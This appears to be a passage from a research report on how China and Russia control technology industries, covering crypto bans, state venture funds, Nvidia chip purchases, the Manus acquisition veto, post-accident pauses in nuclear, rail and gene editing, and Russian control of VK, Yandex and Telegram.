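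Payments are probably the main reason the ban on exchanges held better than the ban on mining. A miner needs electricity and an internet connection, and can earn bitcoin without any customers in China. An exchange has to accept yuan from thousands of strangers, and most of that money passes through a handful of companies. In June 2021 the central bank summoned several of the country's largest banks and Alipay over cryptocurrency trading (People's Bank of China, *The PBC had a regulatory talk with banks and payment institutions*). These companies can screen transactions every day, and they have much more to lose by disobeying than a power station in Xinjiang does.

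Trading itself was harder to stop. The People's Bank of China's *Notice on Further Preventing and Resolving the Risks of Virtual Currency*, from September 2021, said that trading and speculation had been "on the rise recently", four years after the exchanges had closed. *Virtual Currency Business Faces a New Round of Sweeping Crackdowns* (Xie, Zhang and Li, 2026) reports that the 2026 notice goes further and forbids anyone overseas to provide any cryptocurrency service to people in China without permission. The notice also keeps an older rule that courts may refuse to enforce cryptocurrency investments that offend "public order and good customs", so traders who lose their money may have no legal remedy.

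The exchange ban suggests that strong demand is not enough to bring an industry back. Demand was high in all of these cases, but it revived businesses in China only where they could hide. The exchanges' customers traded abroad or with each other, much as parents replaced tutoring companies with individual tutors.

Support from local officials does not seem necessary either. They gain little when a child borrows a login, but children can still evade the rule easily. Local support matters more when an activity is too large to hide from people nearby. A big mine in Xinjiang needs a grid connection, and the power company knows how much electricity it uses, so the mine can operate for years only if somebody with authority over the site chooses not to report it.

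Enforcement is the hardest condition to test, because its strength depends partly on the other conditions. Officials can check five banks every week at little cost, but they can't keep searching every warehouse and spare bedroom. When enforcement weakens, the reason may be the cost of policing thousands of scattered sites rather than a loss of will. In Xinjiang the two probably reinforce each other, because the local authorities who would have to pay for the searches also benefit when the power is sold.

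## Can Beijing steer technology firms towards its own goals?

Miners and tutoring companies could obey by stopping, but a company that the state wants to steer has to do something new. The platform campaign steered founders slightly, by discouraging them from starting businesses that resembled the big platforms. In chips and AI, Beijing has wanted much more, including developing domestic suppliers and keeping companies and researchers in China. So far it has been better at blocking moves it dislikes than at getting the technology it wants.

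### Shares, purchases, listings and quiet instructions

A golden share gives the state influence inside a company for very little money. In April 2021 a state-owned firm backed by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) bought 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns the video apps Douyin and TikTok. The stake gave a government official one of the subsidiary's three board seats. A CAC-backed investor took a similar stake in an Alibaba subsidiary in early 2023. A director hears about plans before the company carries them out, so the state can object early and in private. No public record shows how often these directors have objected. Both subsidiaries handle online content, so the stakes are better evidence of state control over what people watch than over research.

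Firms often resist state-linked investors because such investors tend to interfere with management, according to a field experiment cited in *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* (Cheng, Xu and Yang, 2026).

Government procurement gives domestic suppliers customers while their products are still worse than foreign ones. In late 2023 Beijing told government agencies to favour computers with "safe and reliable" processors, and every processor on its approved list was Chinese. The sales pay for further development, and suppliers learn from their users' complaints. But office computers are much easier to replace than the chips AI companies use to train their models.

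Listing rules influence investors, who want to know where they can eventually sell their shares. Shanghai's STAR Market, the technology board where Ant had planned to list, opened in 2019 for "hard technology" such as chips, biotechnology and advanced machinery, and it admits some companies that have never made a profit. In April 2021 the securities regulator restricted listings on the board by financial technology firms and by firms whose only novelty was their business model. Applicants normally had to spend at least 5% of their revenue, or more than a fixed sum, on research. Officials can easily check reported research spending, but the requirement gives companies a reason to relabel ordinary costs as research.

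Officials also tell companies what to do, often without putting it in writing. This is fast, and it leaves no document for a company to challenge or a foreign government to cite in a trade dispute. Large firms usually listen because they need so many other approvals. Outsiders have trouble telling whether companies comply, since most of the evidence comes from anonymous sources.

### What government venture funds changed

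A government venture fund buys shares in companies with public money, usually alongside private investors, and lets professional managers choose the companies. According to Cheng and colleagues, China had set up more than 1,800 such "guidance funds" by 2023, with a goal of raising $1.52 trillion. Isabelle Zhang, in *The Hidden Trade-off in Public Venture Capital*, puts the money actually committed by 2022 at over $400 billion, which is far below that goal and about two-thirds the size of the American venture capital market.

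Singer and Sheehan report that the state redirected the existing funds towards AI after the national AI plan of 2017, and that it could use them to reach inland provinces where private venture capital was scarce.

Cheng and colleagues assembled records of 415,662 venture investments, of which government funds made 107,109. The government share of deals rose to around 40% by the early 2020s. Compared with private investors, government funds preferred older companies with more capital and put more into manufacturing, but otherwise invested in much the same industries. Some of the government deals probably went to companies that would have found private money anyway, so the 40% share overstates how much investment the state redirected.

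Cheng and colleagues estimated the funds' effects using a change in the budget law. In 2014 the central government made it harder for cities to borrow off the books and to hand out subsidies. Local officials still needed growth to win promotion, so many switched to venture funds. Cities that had relied most on subsidies had to change the most, and the researchers compared them with other cities before and after the reform.

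A city whose earlier subsidies were 10% higher relative to its economy had roughly 3.8% more government venture investments after the reform and about 3.5% more private ones. Private investors often joined the government's deals, perhaps because they took the state's involvement as a sign of quality or future support. But the number of new firms fell by about 0.8%.

The design measures the effect of switching from subsidies to funds, so it can't isolate the effect of the funds. Subsidies can attract people who start a company mainly to collect them, and having fewer such companies would be no great loss. Cheng and colleagues lean towards this kind of explanation because the firms that did enter had more registered capital.

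Isabelle Zhang studied what happens when a city starts a fund, using data from 280 cities over 20 years. Early-stage venture investment rose, but fewer new firms were created. New firms became more common in the sectors the government supported, such as semiconductors and new energy, and less common elsewhere. In 22 interviews, venture capitalists, advisers and lawyers said private investors followed the state's priorities to get further funding, faster approvals and easier listings. Fund managers also had legal protection if they lost money in an approved sector, but faced more liability for losses in other sectors.

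The funds seem to have redirected capital, drawing in private money and crowding out founders in unfashionable industries. It is much less clear whether this produced better technology. Cheng and colleagues found more patents granted and more citations to them, though the increase in patents disappeared when they allowed for different trends in each province. Isabelle Zhang found fewer invention patents, which examiners review in substance, and more design patents, which they don't. The studies could both be right, since they compare different cities and different policy changes, but patents and citations don't measure whether a chip works.

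### Domestic chips and the Nvidia instructions

Beijing has supported semiconductors more than almost any other industry. The third round of its national chip fund, launched in May 2024, had 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). Yet Chinese AI companies still preferred chips from the American company Nvidia, which were faster and came with software their engineers already knew.

In July 2025 Washington said it would again allow sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to satisfy export controls. Beijing responded by discouraging purchases. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws, which the company denied, and officials reportedly asked large technology firms to explain why they needed H20s when they could buy Chinese chips. In September the CAC reportedly told firms to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip designed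 for the Chinese market.

DeepSeek's experience shows that following Beijing's wishes could hamper a firm's work. Officials had reportedly encouraged the company to train its next model on Huawei's chips. After repeated technical failures, it went back to Nvidia's chips for training (the months of computation that create a model) and kept Huawei's for inference (running the finished model for users).

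By July 2026 the government had accepted something close to that division. Officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some of Nvidia's more powerful H200s, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Each firm had to say how many it wanted and why, and the total might stay below 200,000. Firms could use the chips only for training and had to use Chinese chips for inference, according to 권 (2026) in *中, 알리바바·딥시크에 엔비디아 H200 구매 허용 추진*. Analysts quoted by Feng (2026) in *Game-changer?* thought Beijing wanted to relieve a temporary shortage of training capacity without giving up on self-sufficiency.

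The companies had asked for more than twice as many, according to *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026). All these reports trace back to anonymous sources, but if the figure is roughly right, the firms had not accepted domestic chips as a substitute and were waiting for permission to buy foreign ones.

It is also unclear how many H200s reached China. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said in November 2026 that China had largely refused shipments, according to UA.News' *Nvidia stops sales of advanced AI chips in China*. But Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told CNBC that some had arrived in the previous quarter, according to Minval Politika's *Nvidia больше не поставляет в Китай ИИ-чипы H200*. By then Nvidia had stopped selling H200s in China.

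Firms could also get around both governments by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. Leading Chinese laboratories used data centres abroad that had newer chips than the H200. According to Singh's *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms*, it was Washington that moved to close this route, with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 and requires a licence for many such rentals.

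Even public institutions still wanted American chips. Reuters examined 26 Chinese procurement and corporate records from 2026 and found universities and research institutes buying or renting Nvidia processors through local suppliers, according to the Hindustan Times article *Nvidia H200 chips reach Chinese universities through local suppliers and rented servers*. One military-linked university had bought two H200s for its management school. The quantities may be tiny, and the purchases raised questions under American rules, not necessarily Chinese ones. But state universities would presumably be among the easiest buyers for Beijing to redirect.

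Domestic chipmakers did gain ground, and by May 2026 they held 41% of China's market for AI processors, according to IDC figures in The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. Beijing can't take all the credit, because American export controls had been removing Nvidia's best products from the market since 2022. A Chinese buyer who chose Huawei in 2025 may have been following instructions or had nothing better to buy.

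The large firms seem to have held back from direct purchases when officials told them to, and officials can easily monitor a handful of buyers importing through customs. Beijing relented on training, where compliance would have set back its own AI industry.

### The veto of Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus is an AI agent that carries out tasks such as research with little supervision. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, started in Beijing in 2022 and launched Manus in March 2025. That summer the company dismissed dozens of staff in China and moved its core team to Singapore. A source told AFP that the main reason was an American investigation into Butterfly Effect's investor Benchmark Capital under Washington's limits on funding Chinese AI (*Caught between great powers*, 2026). In December Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced that it was buying the company for a reported $2 billion or more.

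On 27 April 2026 the NDRC, the state planning agency, announced that its office for reviewing foreign investment had prohibited Meta's acquisition of the AI startup Manus and ordered the parties to undo it. The one-sentence announcement gave no reasons and did not name Meta, according to the Associated Press's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). *The Manus Decision* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes this as the first publicly confirmed use of the review to unwind a cross-border AI deal.

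China's authority over the sale was not obvious, because an American company was buying a Singaporean one. Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, a legal commentary, reconstructs the argument for it. Chinese law covers investment that foreigners make in China "directly or indirectly". Engineers in Beijing had developed the early version of Manus, so regulators could treat the sale as an indirect purchase of a Chinese project. Review measures in force since 2021 apply when a foreign buyer gains control of key technology. Regulators can order the parties to a completed deal to restore the earlier situation, and the parties can't appeal or sue.

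AFP says Butterfly Effect still had a registered company in China, but Morgan Lewis says the start-up had dissolved it. If Morgan Lewis is right, Beijing based its claim almost entirely on where the technology and the team came from, and the same reasoning would cover a great many start-ups abroad.

Geopolitechs' *NDRC's Manus Decision and China's CFIUS* points out that many lawyers had expected Beijing to use export controls rather than an investment review. The commerce ministry had said in January that it would examine the deal under export-control rules, along with rules on data and overseas investment. But the relevant export-control entry covers only certain AI technologies designed for Chinese and minority languages, and Chambers found no public evidence that Manus's technology qualified. The investment review gave officials much more discretion.

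Meta and Manus unwound their deal after China's order, although a person briefed on the decision had told the Financial Times that a completed deal was hard to unwind and that the order was mostly a warning, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026) reported that Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus by June. The founders and earlier investors bought the company back, and in September Manus said it was operating independently again, according to Exame's *Sob pressão de Pequim, IA Manus se separa da Meta* (2026). On 8 October Manus announced more than $500 million in new funding led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, with Tencent also investing, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026).

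The process took about five months. Beijing had no direct power over Meta's headquarters or a Singaporean company's share register, but it did have power over people, and in March the authorities had reportedly stopped two of the co-founders from leaving China. The parties have not explained why they complied, so it is hard to know how much this mattered. Nor can anyone check how much Meta's engineers retained of what they had learned. The order reversed the sale but did not make Manus return to China or work on anything the state had chosen.

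Beijing seems to have warned other companies too. Officials informally advised Moonshot AI, StepFun and ByteDance not to take American or other foreign investment without clearance, according to media reports summarized in Sinolytics' *No more middle ground*. Deng's *Despite blocking Meta's Manus deal, China says 'door open'* quotes an NDRC spokesman as saying the government had "never required" technology firms to refuse foreign investment. Both accounts can be true, because officials can ask firms to get permission without telling them to refuse. The securities regulator has also been steering companies away from offshore holding structures when they list in Hong Kong, according to Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026). Without such a structure, the listed company is incorporated on the mainland, which makes it much harder to move to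 Singapore.

### Travel limits on AI researchers

China has long restricted travel by nuclear scientists and executives of state firms. In 2025 officials advised leading AI founders and researchers to avoid the United States, but did not ban travel there. In 2026 they began requiring some staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before any foreign trip, according to *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. Officials choose people by their importance to the country, so a junior researcher could need approval when a manager does not.

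The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) reported that by late September the requirement covered the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips. Separate State Council rules, in force since 15 September, allow exit bans on people who endanger "industrial or technological" security, according to AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). They also cover people who break technology export rules, according to Pandey's *China Tightens Travel Rules, Imposes Exit Bans* (2026).

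The State Council rules are public, but what we know about the approval system comes from Bloomberg's unnamed sources, and nobody has published the number of people affected. The limits should be easy to enforce, because the state issues passports and checks travellers at the border. But they may backfire if ambitious engineers leave earlier in their careers, before anyone considers them important enough to keep. Those already abroad have one more reason not to return. Keeping researchers in the country also doesn't guarantee that they will be productive.

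### Too much of what Beijing asked for

Local governments sometimes respond too strongly to Beijing's steering. Most government venture funds belong to cities, and Isabelle Zhang notes that these funds must invest in approved sectors and within the sponsoring city. When Beijing publishes a list of favoured industries, each city therefore has a reason to build its own. After 2017, provinces competed to become national centres for AI. In chips, the best-known failure was Hongxin, a Wuhan company that planned a 128 billion yuan project with local government support and collapsed without producing anything commercially.

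Xi complained about this duplication in July 2025, asking whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. But local officials had done what national policy encouraged.

Electric cars and solar panels show how hard it is to slow such a boom. The Politburo warned against "involution" in July 2024. In May 2025 BYD, the largest electric-car maker, cut prices on 22 models by up to 34%, and competitors followed. Officials summoned the manufacturers, and 17 of them promised to pay suppliers within 60 days. China still increased its output of electric and plug-in hybrid cars from about 12.9 million in 2024 to about 16.6 million in 2025. This growth does not prove that the campaign failed, because officials were targeting price wars more than output, but the additional cars made it harder for manufacturers to raise prices.

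By the end of 2024, the world's solar factories, most of them in China, could make more than 1,000 gigawatts of panels a year, roughly twice what customers were buying. Official pressure had some effect on prices. Polysilicon, the main raw material, rose from about 35 yuan a kilogram in mid-2025 to more than 50 by September. But higher prices give idle plants a reason to restart, and a producer that closes capacity helps its competitors more than itself.

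The producers could solve that problem by agreeing to cut output together, and they planned a jointly owned company to buy and close surplus plants. In January 2026 SAMR warned them not to agree on production or prices, because doing so would break antitrust law. Beijing could instead order particular plants to close, but it would have to choose which cities lost jobs and tax revenue, and those cities had often helped pay for the plants.

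## Has China paused strategic technologies after accidents?

Physical danger played little part in the campaigns against platforms, tutors and miners. Apart from the 2026 freeze on robotaxis, three cases give the best evidence of how Beijing responds when a technology it prizes proves dangerous: nuclear power after the Fukushima disaster, high-speed rail after the Wenzhou train crash, and human embryo editing after a scientist in Shenzhen produced gene-edited babies. The authorities reacted within days each time but did not impose a full pause.

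### Nuclear approvals after Fukushima

China's State Council suspended approvals of new nuclear power stations on 16 March 2011 so that it could revise safety standards, according to Xinhua's *China freezes nuke plants approvals* (2011). Five days earlier, an earthquake and tsunami had crippled the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The suspension was a precaution, since China had not had a serious nuclear accident of its own.

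The State Council also ordered safety checks at every plant and held back four reactors it had already approved, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in China*. But operating reactors kept running, and construction continued on 25 others. Two of these started up during the pause, according to World Nuclear News' *China's emerging nuclear power policy*.

Between March and December 2011, inspectors assessed how well 41 reactors could withstand earthquakes, floods, fires and other hazards, Nuclear Engineering International reported. The government concluded that the reactors were safe. The environment ministry was less confident, partly because China had so many reactor types and safety standards. It estimated that improvements would cost 80 billion yuan (about $13 billion) over three years.

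Some officials had wanted to slow nuclear construction before the Fukushima accident. In January 2011 the State Council's research office warned that provinces and companies were too eager to build, and that the nuclear safety regulator had only 1,000 staff and would need more than four times as many by 2020. Fukushima gave these officials an opportunity to slow construction, much as Jack Ma's speech gave one to the central bankers who already wanted to regulate Ant.

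The State Council ended the suspension on 24 October 2012, after 19 months. It would approve only a "small number" of projects before 2015, all on the coast and meeting the newer Generation III safety standards. Before the accident, some energy officials expected as many as 40 projects in 2011–15, according to China Daily's *China to resume construction of nuclear plants* (2012).

The South China Morning Post's *China’s cabinet approves two new nuclear power plants* reports a much longer pause of four years, ending in 2015. Both dates may be right. Two of the reactors on which work began in late 2012 already had approval, because they were among the four that the State Council had held back. Entirely new plants apparently had to wait longer.

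The government then approved no new projects from 2016 to 2018, according to Sixth Tone (2019). Fukushima was probably only part of the reason. Planners had intended to build many copies of the AP1000, an American Generation III design, but the first four in China had trouble with their coolant pumps and were not finished until 2018. The government had insisted on safer designs, so the industry's growth depended on these delayed reactors.

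### What the nuclear pause cost

Before the Fukushima accident, China's official target was 40 gigawatts (GW) of nuclear capacity by 2020, but planners expected to raise it to about 80 GW. In 2012 the government set the target at 58 GW. China has missed its nuclear targets in three successive five-year plans, according to CSIS's *China’s Nuclear Energy Priorities Under Its 15th Five-Year Plan*.

| End of year | Target | Capacity reached |
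|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 40 GW | About 27 GW |
| 2020 | 58 GW | About 50 GW |
| 2025 | 70 GW | About 62 GW |

The suspension explains little of the 2015 shortfall, which was the largest. Chinese reactors take five to seven years to build, according to Energy Connects' *China Keeps Pushing Nuclear Power With Ambitious Growth Target* (2026), so a reactor approved in 2011 would not have been running by 2015 anyway. The 2015 target depended on finishing nearly everything already under construction, and many of those projects ran late. The suspension better explains the 2020 shortfall, and the lack of approvals from 2016 to 2018 better explains the 2025 shortfall, though the pandemic also disrupted supplies.

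China could easily bear the delay because nuclear power supplied only about 1.8% of its electricity in 2011 and coal plants could cover any shortfall. The industry has since recovered. The State Council has approved at least ten reactors a year since 2022, and on 1 October 2026 China had 64 operable reactors and 39 under construction, according to the World Nuclear Association's *China* (2026).

Inland nuclear projects have not recovered. Jiang (2012), in *Inland projects suspended in wake of Fukushima*, reported that the developer of the Taohuajiang plant in Hunan province had moved major equipment and staff to a site on the Liaoning coast. The Hunan project had a planned budget of 67 billion yuan, and its first reactor was due to open in 2015. Officials worried that inland plants could pollute rivers and would need too much water during droughts.

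The State Council had ruled out inland plants only until 2015. But Yurman, citing the World Nuclear Association, counted 31 proposed inland reactors, none of them approved for construction. The eight reactors that the State Council approved on 31 July 2026 were all in coastal provinces, according to Caixin's *Beijing Clears Eight New Reactors as China Accelerates Nuclear Buildout* (2026). A pause of about three years has become close to a halt, although the government never announced a halt. The restriction was probably easy to maintain because companies could build on the coast instead.

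### The Wenzhou train crash

On 23 July 2011 a high-speed train ran into the back of another on a viaduct near Wenzhou, in eastern China. The crash killed 40 people, injured 172 and caused losses of more than $30 million, according to Yang and Cao (2012). Lightning had damaged signalling equipment, which then wrongly showed the track as empty.

The authorities tried to control the news. Workers broke up wrecked carriages and buried them beside the track, which angered many people who suspected a cover-up. Propaganda officials reportedly told news outlets not to send reporters to the scene or connect the crash with the wider high-speed rail programme, but even some state-owned outlets disobeyed. Lawyers in Wenzhou were told not to take cases from victims' families, and the city's judicial bureau later apologized for those instructions.

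Public anger probably made it harder for the leadership to treat the crash as a local matter. Premier Wen Jiabao went to Wenzhou on 28 July and promised an open investigation. When the government missed its 20 November deadline for publishing the results, state media criticized the delay, according to Claims Journal's *China Blames 54 Officials for Bullet Train Crash* (2011).

The railway minister ordered a two-month safety check the day after the Wenzhou crash. *Wenzhou train crash 'due to design failures'* (Xin, 2011) reports that the State Council decided on 10 August to lower train speeds. The council also suspended approvals of new high-speed lines. Trains that had run at 250 km/h slowed to 200 km/h, and the last 350 km/h services slowed to 300 km/h by the end of the month.

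The pause in approvals seems to have lasted less than five months. Xinhua reported on 30 December that the authorities had approved a $1.4 billion high-speed line between Xi'an and its airport, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Report Blames Control System Flaws for Chinese High-Speed Rail Crash* (2012). Investigators had published their findings two days earlier.

The lower speeds lasted much longer. Trains did not return to 350 km/h until September 2017, when a new generation of Chinese trains began running at that speed between Beijing and Shanghai. The crash was only one reason for the six years of lower speeds, since the railway ministry had already begun reducing top speeds before July 2011. Slower trains helped reassure passengers but did not fix the faulty signals, and the moving train at Wenzhou was travelling at only 99 km/h when it hit the other.

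The government punished 54 people. Two of the three men it held mainly responsible, the former railway minister Liu Zhijun and his deputy chief engineer, were already under investigation for misconduct when the crash happened, according to Beijing Review (2011). The leadership risked little by blaming officials it had already removed. In March 2013, the government made a more lasting change by abolishing the railway ministry, which had both run and regulated the trains. The ministry's corruption and debts were also reasons to break it up.

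The Wenzhou train crash had little long-term effect on the growth of China's high-speed rail industry. In 2011 the government planned to have about 16,000 kilometres of high-speed line by 2020, and by the end of 2020 the country had almost 38,000.

### He Jiankui and the gene-edited babies

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, announced that he had used CRISPR, a gene-editing tool, on the embryos of twin girls to make them immune to HIV. Scientists call this germline editing because any change to an embryo's DNA can pass to later generations. The announcement caused an outcry, and the authorities immediately began an investigation (Zhang, 2019, *Man sentenced for illegal medical practice*). The science ministry ordered the people involved to stop their work.

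On 30 December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced the scientist He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. It also convicted two colleagues, according to Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019). A third edited baby had been born by then. Scientific American reported that investigators found the team had falsified regulatory paperwork, and that all three defendants pleaded guilty.

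The charge was illegal medical practice. Chinese rules had forbidden germline editing for reproduction since 2003, but no criminal law dealt with it specifically. An amendment to the Criminal Law, in force since March 2021, makes it a crime to implant a gene-edited or cloned human embryo, with a maximum sentence of seven years. The Civil Code, in force since January 2021, requires research on human genes and embryos to respect ethical principles and avoid endangering health. In 2023 the government extended its rules on ethics review from hospitals to universities and research institutes. Guidelines issued in 2024 rule out clinical research on germline editing.

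This was a halt rather than a pause, because the government had not previously allowed gene-edited babies and has set no date for allowing them. China gave up very little, since no Chinese company earned money from edited babies and scientists could still use gene editing to treat patients or study embryos in the laboratory.

The case is stronger evidence that Beijing will punish such experiments than that it can detect them. He Jiankui's experiment became public because he wanted credit for it. The authorities might have taken much longer to find a team that kept quiet, since fertility clinics already have the embryos and much of the equipment needed.

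### Japan and Germany went further

Democracies can also stop a strategic industry, and after Fukushima, Japan and Germany stopped far more than China did. Thirteen reactors closed permanently worldwide in 2011, twelve of them because of the accident, according to the IAEA's *2012 年国际核电状况与前景* (2012). Those twelve were the four wrecked reactors in Japan and eight reactors in Germany.

The German government acted slightly faster than Beijing after the Fukushima accident. On 15 March 2011 it ordered the country's seven oldest reactors to shut for three months. That summer parliament voted to keep those seven and an eighth closed, and to phase out the remaining nine by the end of 2022. The last three stopped in April 2023, after a short extension during the energy crisis. German courts later ruled that the first shutdown order was unlawful, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay the power companies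 about €2.4 billion in compensation for the phase-out. Ant and Didi had no realistic prospect of winning a similar case against the Chinese government.

Japan's reactors shut down without a general order. They have to stop for inspection roughly every 13 months, and after the accident local governors would not agree to restart them. By May 2012 none was running. The government that took office that December wanted to restart them, but new safety rules, lawsuits and local opposition slowed this, and only 14 had restarted by the end of 2025.

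Japan and Germany gave up much more electricity than China did, since nuclear power had supplied more than a quarter of Japan's and over a fifth of Germany's. Their closures show that a state does not need despotic power to halt an industry. They do not show that democracies are better able to do so, because China's leaders never tried to close their reactors. In Japan, many people could block a restart, which helped to keep the reactors closed. Fewer people could block Beijing's decisions, so its pause was easier both to impose and to lift.

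### What made these pauses possible

All three Chinese cases began with an event that the authorities could not plausibly deny, even when they tried to limit news coverage. The authorities also knew whom to stop, whereas they had to search thousands of flats and warehouses to find tutors and miners. A few state-owned companies built the reactors, one ministry ran the railways, and He Jiankui had given his name to the press.

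Beijing also had no reason to fear that a rival would gain decisively from the delay. Japan and Germany were closing reactors, no foreign railway could take over the Beijing–Shanghai route, and most countries with advanced biology also banned gene-edited babies. China may have lost some prestige and export sales by slowing its nuclear programme, but the slowdown did not threaten its security.

China faced no rival in any of these cases, so they can't show whether Beijing would still have paused if a competitor had been about to pull ahead. An accident alone is also not enough to bring about a pause. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, the Chinese government said it would not change its nuclear plans, and it began building the Daya Bay plant near Hong Kong the next year, although more than a million residents had signed a petition against it. China had no nuclear power stations at the time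 and badly wanted its first. In 2011 it had more than a dozen, with dozens more on the way, and could wait for the next ones.

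## How far does the Russian state control its technology firms?

Russia's two best-known internet companies, the social network VKontakte and the search engine Yandex, have both passed to owners acceptable to the Kremlin. China, by contrast, mostly disciplined its internet companies without replacing their shareholders, though it took golden shares in a few subsidiaries. The Russian state can also now cripple foreign services that it could not block in 2018. This control has not brought Russian AI close to the frontier.

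### How VKontakte changed hands

Pavel Durov co-founded VKontakte in 2006, and it soon became Russia's largest social network. In December 2011, during protests against a rigged parliamentary election, the Federal Security Service (FSB) asked him to close opposition groups on the site. He refused and published the request. In April 2013 police searched the company's offices over a claim that Durov had driven into a traffic policeman. The same month, the investment fund United Capital Partners bought 48% of the company from his co-founders. The fund's head had links to state oil companies but denied acting for the Kremlin.

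Durov sold his own 12% stake in January 2014 to a business partner of the metals billionaire Alisher Usmanov, and left Russia that April after losing his job as chief executive. According to the CNN report *Russia is restricting access to Telegram* (Kottasová, Saltman and colleagues, 2026), he said the Kremlin had asked the site to hand over Ukrainian users' data. Usmanov's Mail.ru Group bought the fund's stake in September 2014 for about $1.5 billion and later renamed itself VK.

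In December 2021 Usmanov's holding company sold its stake in VK to the insurer Sogaz, and companies tied to the state gas producer Gazprom took control of most of the votes. The new chief executive was Vladimir Kiriyenko, whose father is first deputy head of the presidential administration, according to 24 Kanal's *Apple удалила все приложения российского VK из App Store*. Kottasová and colleagues call VK state-owned, which fairly describes who controls it, though the government holds no majority in its own name.

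Each step was a sale that the buyer paid for, so it is hard to prove how much of the pressure came from the Kremlin. The whole process took more than eight years. Ermoshina and Musiani (2021) found in interviews for *The Telegram ban* that technical experts and activists, some of VKontakte's most skilled users, largely deserted the site after Mail.ru took over. But most people stayed. VKontakte still reached 93.5 million people a month in August 2025, according to Kommersant's *В неохватном долгу*.

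### Yandex, from golden share to forced sale

Yandex was harder for the state to control because its parent company was Dutch and, from 2011, its shares traded on Nasdaq in New York. In 2009 Yandex sold a golden share to Sberbank, the largest state bank, for one euro. The share let the bank veto any sale of more than 25% of the company but gave it no say in daily business.

In 2019 a member of parliament proposed limiting foreign ownership of important internet companies to 20%, and Yandex's shares plunged. That November the company negotiated a compromise that moved the golden share to a new Public Interest Foundation, whose board included representatives of Russian universities, a business lobby and Yandex's managers. The foundation could block anyone from accumulating 10% of the company and veto transfers of important technology or Russian users' personal data. It could also nominate two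 directors of the Dutch parent and temporarily replace the head of the Russian business in certain emergencies. The member of parliament then withdrew his bill.

The state had already gained influence over Yandex's news service, the country's main online news page, which showed the day's top headlines to tens of millions of people. A law in force since 2017 made large news aggregators liable for false reports unless they came from registered media. Yandex therefore drew its top headlines from outlets that the authorities could close. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Lev Gershenzon, a former head of the service, publicly told his old colleagues that at least 30 million people were seeing a front page with no war on it. That September, Yandex traded the service, its home page and its blogging platform for the food delivery business of VK, a company under the Kremlin's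 influence.

Yandex's Dutch parent agreed to sell the rest of the Russian business in February 2024 and completed the sale in July. The price was 475 billion roubles, about $5.2 billion, with at least half in cash and the rest in the parent's own shares. Yandex had been worth about $30 billion in late 2021. The war had already destroyed much of that value, and the Russian government then required owners from "unfriendly" countries to sell at a discount of at least 50%. The buyers were a group of Yandex's senior managers, a fund owned by the oil company Lukoil, and three little-known businessmen.

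The Russian government could decide Yandex's future without buying it, because no foreign owner could leave without official approval. But Yandex's parent company kept about 1,300 staff, a data centre in Finland and several young businesses abroad, and renamed itself Nebius. In September 2025 Nebius signed a $17.4 billion contract to supply Microsoft with computing power for AI. That is more than three times what the buyers paid for all of Yandex's Russian business, although contract revenue isn't the same as a company's value. Nebius succeeded partly because it could buy Nvidia's chips and raise money in the West, which Yandex could no longer do.

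### Why the 2018 ban on Telegram failed

After leaving VKontakte, Durov concentrated on Telegram, a messaging app he had founded with his brother in 2013. The FSB demanded the keys to decrypt its users' messages. Telegram replied that its design made this impossible, and on 13 April 2018 a court ordered the service blocked.

Roskomnadzor, the communications regulator, told internet providers to block the numerical internet addresses that Telegram was using. Telegram then moved its traffic between addresses rented from Amazon and Google, which thousands of other services also used. By late April Roskomnadzor had blacklisted almost 18 million addresses, according to The Moscow Times' *Amazon, Google Still Uncooperative in Telegram Ban, Says Russian Regulator* (2018). Fortune (2020) reported that the blocking accidentally knocked out the websites of universities and national media, while Telegram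 mostly kept working.

Ermoshina and Musiani found that small and medium-sized providers did not always carry out the order to block Telegram, so their customers could sometimes open it without any special tools. The 23 people they interviewed were mostly critics of Roskomnadzor, and none worked for the largest telecoms companies. But the number of Telegram users doubled during the ban, from about 15 million to 30 million, which supports their account.

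The ban on Telegram had little support even among officials. Pigman notes in *In memoriam* that the head of Roskomnadzor, the Kremlin's spokesman and the foreign ministry all stayed on the app. In spring 2020 the government was using it to inform people about COVID-19, and some members of parliament proposed lifting the ban to spare the state further embarrassment. Roskomnadzor lifted it on 18 June 2020, praising Durov's willingness to fight terrorism, according to Meduza (2020). By then it was blocking only about 650,000 IP addresses.

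Pigman treats the affair as a failure of state capacity in two senses: the regulator could not filter the app, and the political elite would not obey the decision. The second sounds more like a lack of will, since a government serious about the ban could have started by telling its own ministries to stop using the app.

### What changed in the network

Until 2019 Roskomnadzor kept a list of banned sites and left each provider to choose how to block them. A law signed in May 2019 instead required providers to install filtering devices that Roskomnadzor supplies and controls remotely. These devices, called TSPU from the Russian for "technical means of countering threats", inspect the traffic itself as well as its destination addresses.

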